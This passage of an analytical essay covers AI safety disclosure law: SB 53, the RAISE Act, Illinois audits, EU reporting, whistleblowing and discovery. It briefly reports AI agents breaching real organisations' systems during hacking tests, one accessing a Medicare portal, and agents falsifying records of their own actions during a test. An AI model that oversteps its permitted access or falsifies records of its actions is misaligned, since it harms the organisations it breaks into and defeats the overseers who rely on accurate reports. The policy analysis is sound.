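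Regulators can fine a developer for breaking its own framework only if the developer's commitments are clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate", and some weakened their commitments without logging the changes. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

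The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. They still suggest that companies have an awkward incentive to make vague promises, because precise ones give prosecutors more to enforce. The fine may not matter much in either case. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the attorney general can fine under SB 53, though fines for several violations could add up.

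### Disclosure to officials and to the public

Officials who can see evidence withheld from the public can reopen a claim, but scientists without that access can't. In the EU, signatories give the AI Office their model reports, normally without redactions, while the public may get only a summary. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, and order a recall. An official who doubted a developer's score could therefore have the test run again, but nobody would have to publish the new result.

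American states give officials less information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are the only regular official record of models that a company has not released. Both the summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from public-records law. California's legislators justified the exemption by finding that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

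From 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised incident totals. These will give researchers a rough base rate but will not show them which system cards to reread. New York's act leaves more room for change, because it lets the office that administers it consider further publication requirements, including information about incidents after they happen.

According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York had each considered requiring them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists audits among the provisions that New York dropped.

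The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. A late draft of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer then sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private firm it hired may see more than the attorney general does.

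The audit covers whether the developer followed the act and its own framework. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the developer's tests were too weak to detect a dangerous ability, as long as the framework didn't require better ones.

### Two incidents that surfaced late

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three breaches of real organisations, the earliest from April. The company found them because it had kept about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and went back to search them.

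Keeping only a small sample of the transcripts would not have been enough. If each of the three incidents had occupied one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts once it had the test scores, nobody could have searched them. The original scores would have remained unchanged, with no sign that some of the targets were real.

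OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. It knew about the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the event. With that delay, an agency that kept its access logs for only 60 days would have lost its own record and had to rely on OpenAI's.

The American laws would probably not have required a report of either event. They define a critical safety incident as one of the following:

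- a theft of model weights, or other tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A model that breaks into a company's systems without hurting anyone fits none of the first three. The fourth might cover the agents in the Hugging Face attack, some of which falsified records of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents had materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the public might not know.

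If the Medicare access had qualified for reporting and OpenAI had discovered it before 26 August, California's 15-day limit would have expired before 10 September. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have expired by then if OpenAI had discovered the access on any date in August. But those reports go to state officials, and none of the three acts requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into. The EU Code is broader because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents to report within five days, but those reports also go to officials.

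### Legal protection for employees

Reporting rules depend on someone inside the company recognising an incident and being willing to mention it. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained, according to a California State Assembly analysis, that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

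SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them reads transcripts that contradict a published risk summary, they may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

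The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. The employees who spoke to Axios in November could not have relied on this provision for those conversations, nor could someone who took the same transcripts to METR without the company's permission. An engineer outside the safety teams has to use California's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower section, while Illinois' has one that resembles California's.

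A protected report can start an official inquiry. It doesn't publish the transcripts, and California exempts the report itself from its public-records law.

### Results that governments keep

The federal government has been more secretive than some of the companies it tests. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its testing framework by the beginning of August. In September, the framework was still confidential and had no publication date, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place.

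OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". A company could say this after a clean result or after the testers had found serious faults and helped to fix them, so the comment has a likelihood ratio close to 1. When a developer says nothing, readers don't know whether a review took place, so its silence is even harder to interpret than a gap in a system card.

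The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework. The government could do so without releasing any model's results. Readers would then know what the testers looked for and what standard they applied, so they could learn something from a statement that a model had passed.

Secrecy is easier to defend for individual results that describe a working attack or an unfixed weakness than for the mere fact that a review happened.

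### Lawsuits and official investigations

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The other side can't refuse merely because the documents are confidential, though a judge may restrict who reads them. Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them. This duty can cover transcripts and internal messages that SB 53 leaves out.

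The state AI laws don't give private citizens a new right to sue. This is explicit in the New York and Illinois laws, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. Someone harmed by an AI system can still sue under ordinary law, such as negligence, and use discovery in that lawsuit.

Legal discovery can reveal unpublished research, as it did in a lawsuit by American school districts against social media companies. Reuters reported in November 2025 on a court filing that described "Project Mercury", a 2020 study by Meta and the survey company Nielsen. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work without publishing the findings. Its spokesman said the company stopped because the study's method was flawed.

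The two accounts could both be partly true, since a study can be flawed and also produce an unwelcome result. To judge them, an outsider would need the study's design, its numbers, and some evidence of whether Meta objected to the method before or after it saw the result. The filing was also selective, because opposing lawyers chose the extracts to help win their case. But it revealed that the study existed, about five years after Meta ran it, so critics could ask for it specifically.

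Official investigators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The New York attorney general's case over paroxetine led GlaxoSmithKline to post summaries of its trials, and the European Commission can now demand documents from AI developers under the AI Act. Investigators usually keep what they collect confidential until they bring a case. Many inquiries end in a settlement, which can change what a company does without the public learning which of its earlier claims were wrong.

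### Objections to broader disclosure

Legislators have most readily accepted objections based on security and trade secrets, and all three state laws permit redaction for both. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments to the Illinois bill added procedures to protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. In California, the developer decides whether a redaction is necessary, and no official routinely compares the redacted and full versions. A regulator with confidential access, as in the first RAISE Act, could check that decision without publishing the secret.

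The reason for withholding information can also lapse. A training method, for example, may lose its commercial value within a year or two. Even then, California never requires the developer to publish the redacted information, and the developer may delete it after five years.

The cost of keeping records is a weaker objection for companies of this size. If each of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts were a million tokens long, at roughly four bytes per token, they would take up about 0.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Reading and redacting them costs far more, but a duty to keep records doesn't require anyone to read them until a dispute arises. SB 53 also limits the paperwork, because a system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

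The most serious objection to mandatory disclosure is that it could make companies test less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) showed that firms may have more reason to investigate their products when they can stay silent about bad results. Suppose a developer thinks a test has an 80% chance of a clean result, worth $5 million in extra sales, and a 20% chance of an alarming one that would cost it $50 million if published. If the developer can hide the alarming result and readers don't penalise its silence, the test is worth $4 million on average. If it must publish either way, the test loses $6 million on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50), so the developer is better off not testing.

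A legal duty to test removes a developer's choice not to. The EU Code requires developers to run evaluations as well as report on them. Under SB 53, skipping a test is a violation only if the developer committed to that test in its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework still has an incentive not to test.

Staff may also write less frankly if they expect a regulator or a plaintiff to read what they write. This is a good reason to treat an internal memo about a worrying result differently from the result itself. Computers record test transcripts automatically, and a retention law doesn't change a model's answers. Legislators could require developers to preserve transcripts, prompts and scores for years while leaving internal discussion to the ordinary rules of discovery.
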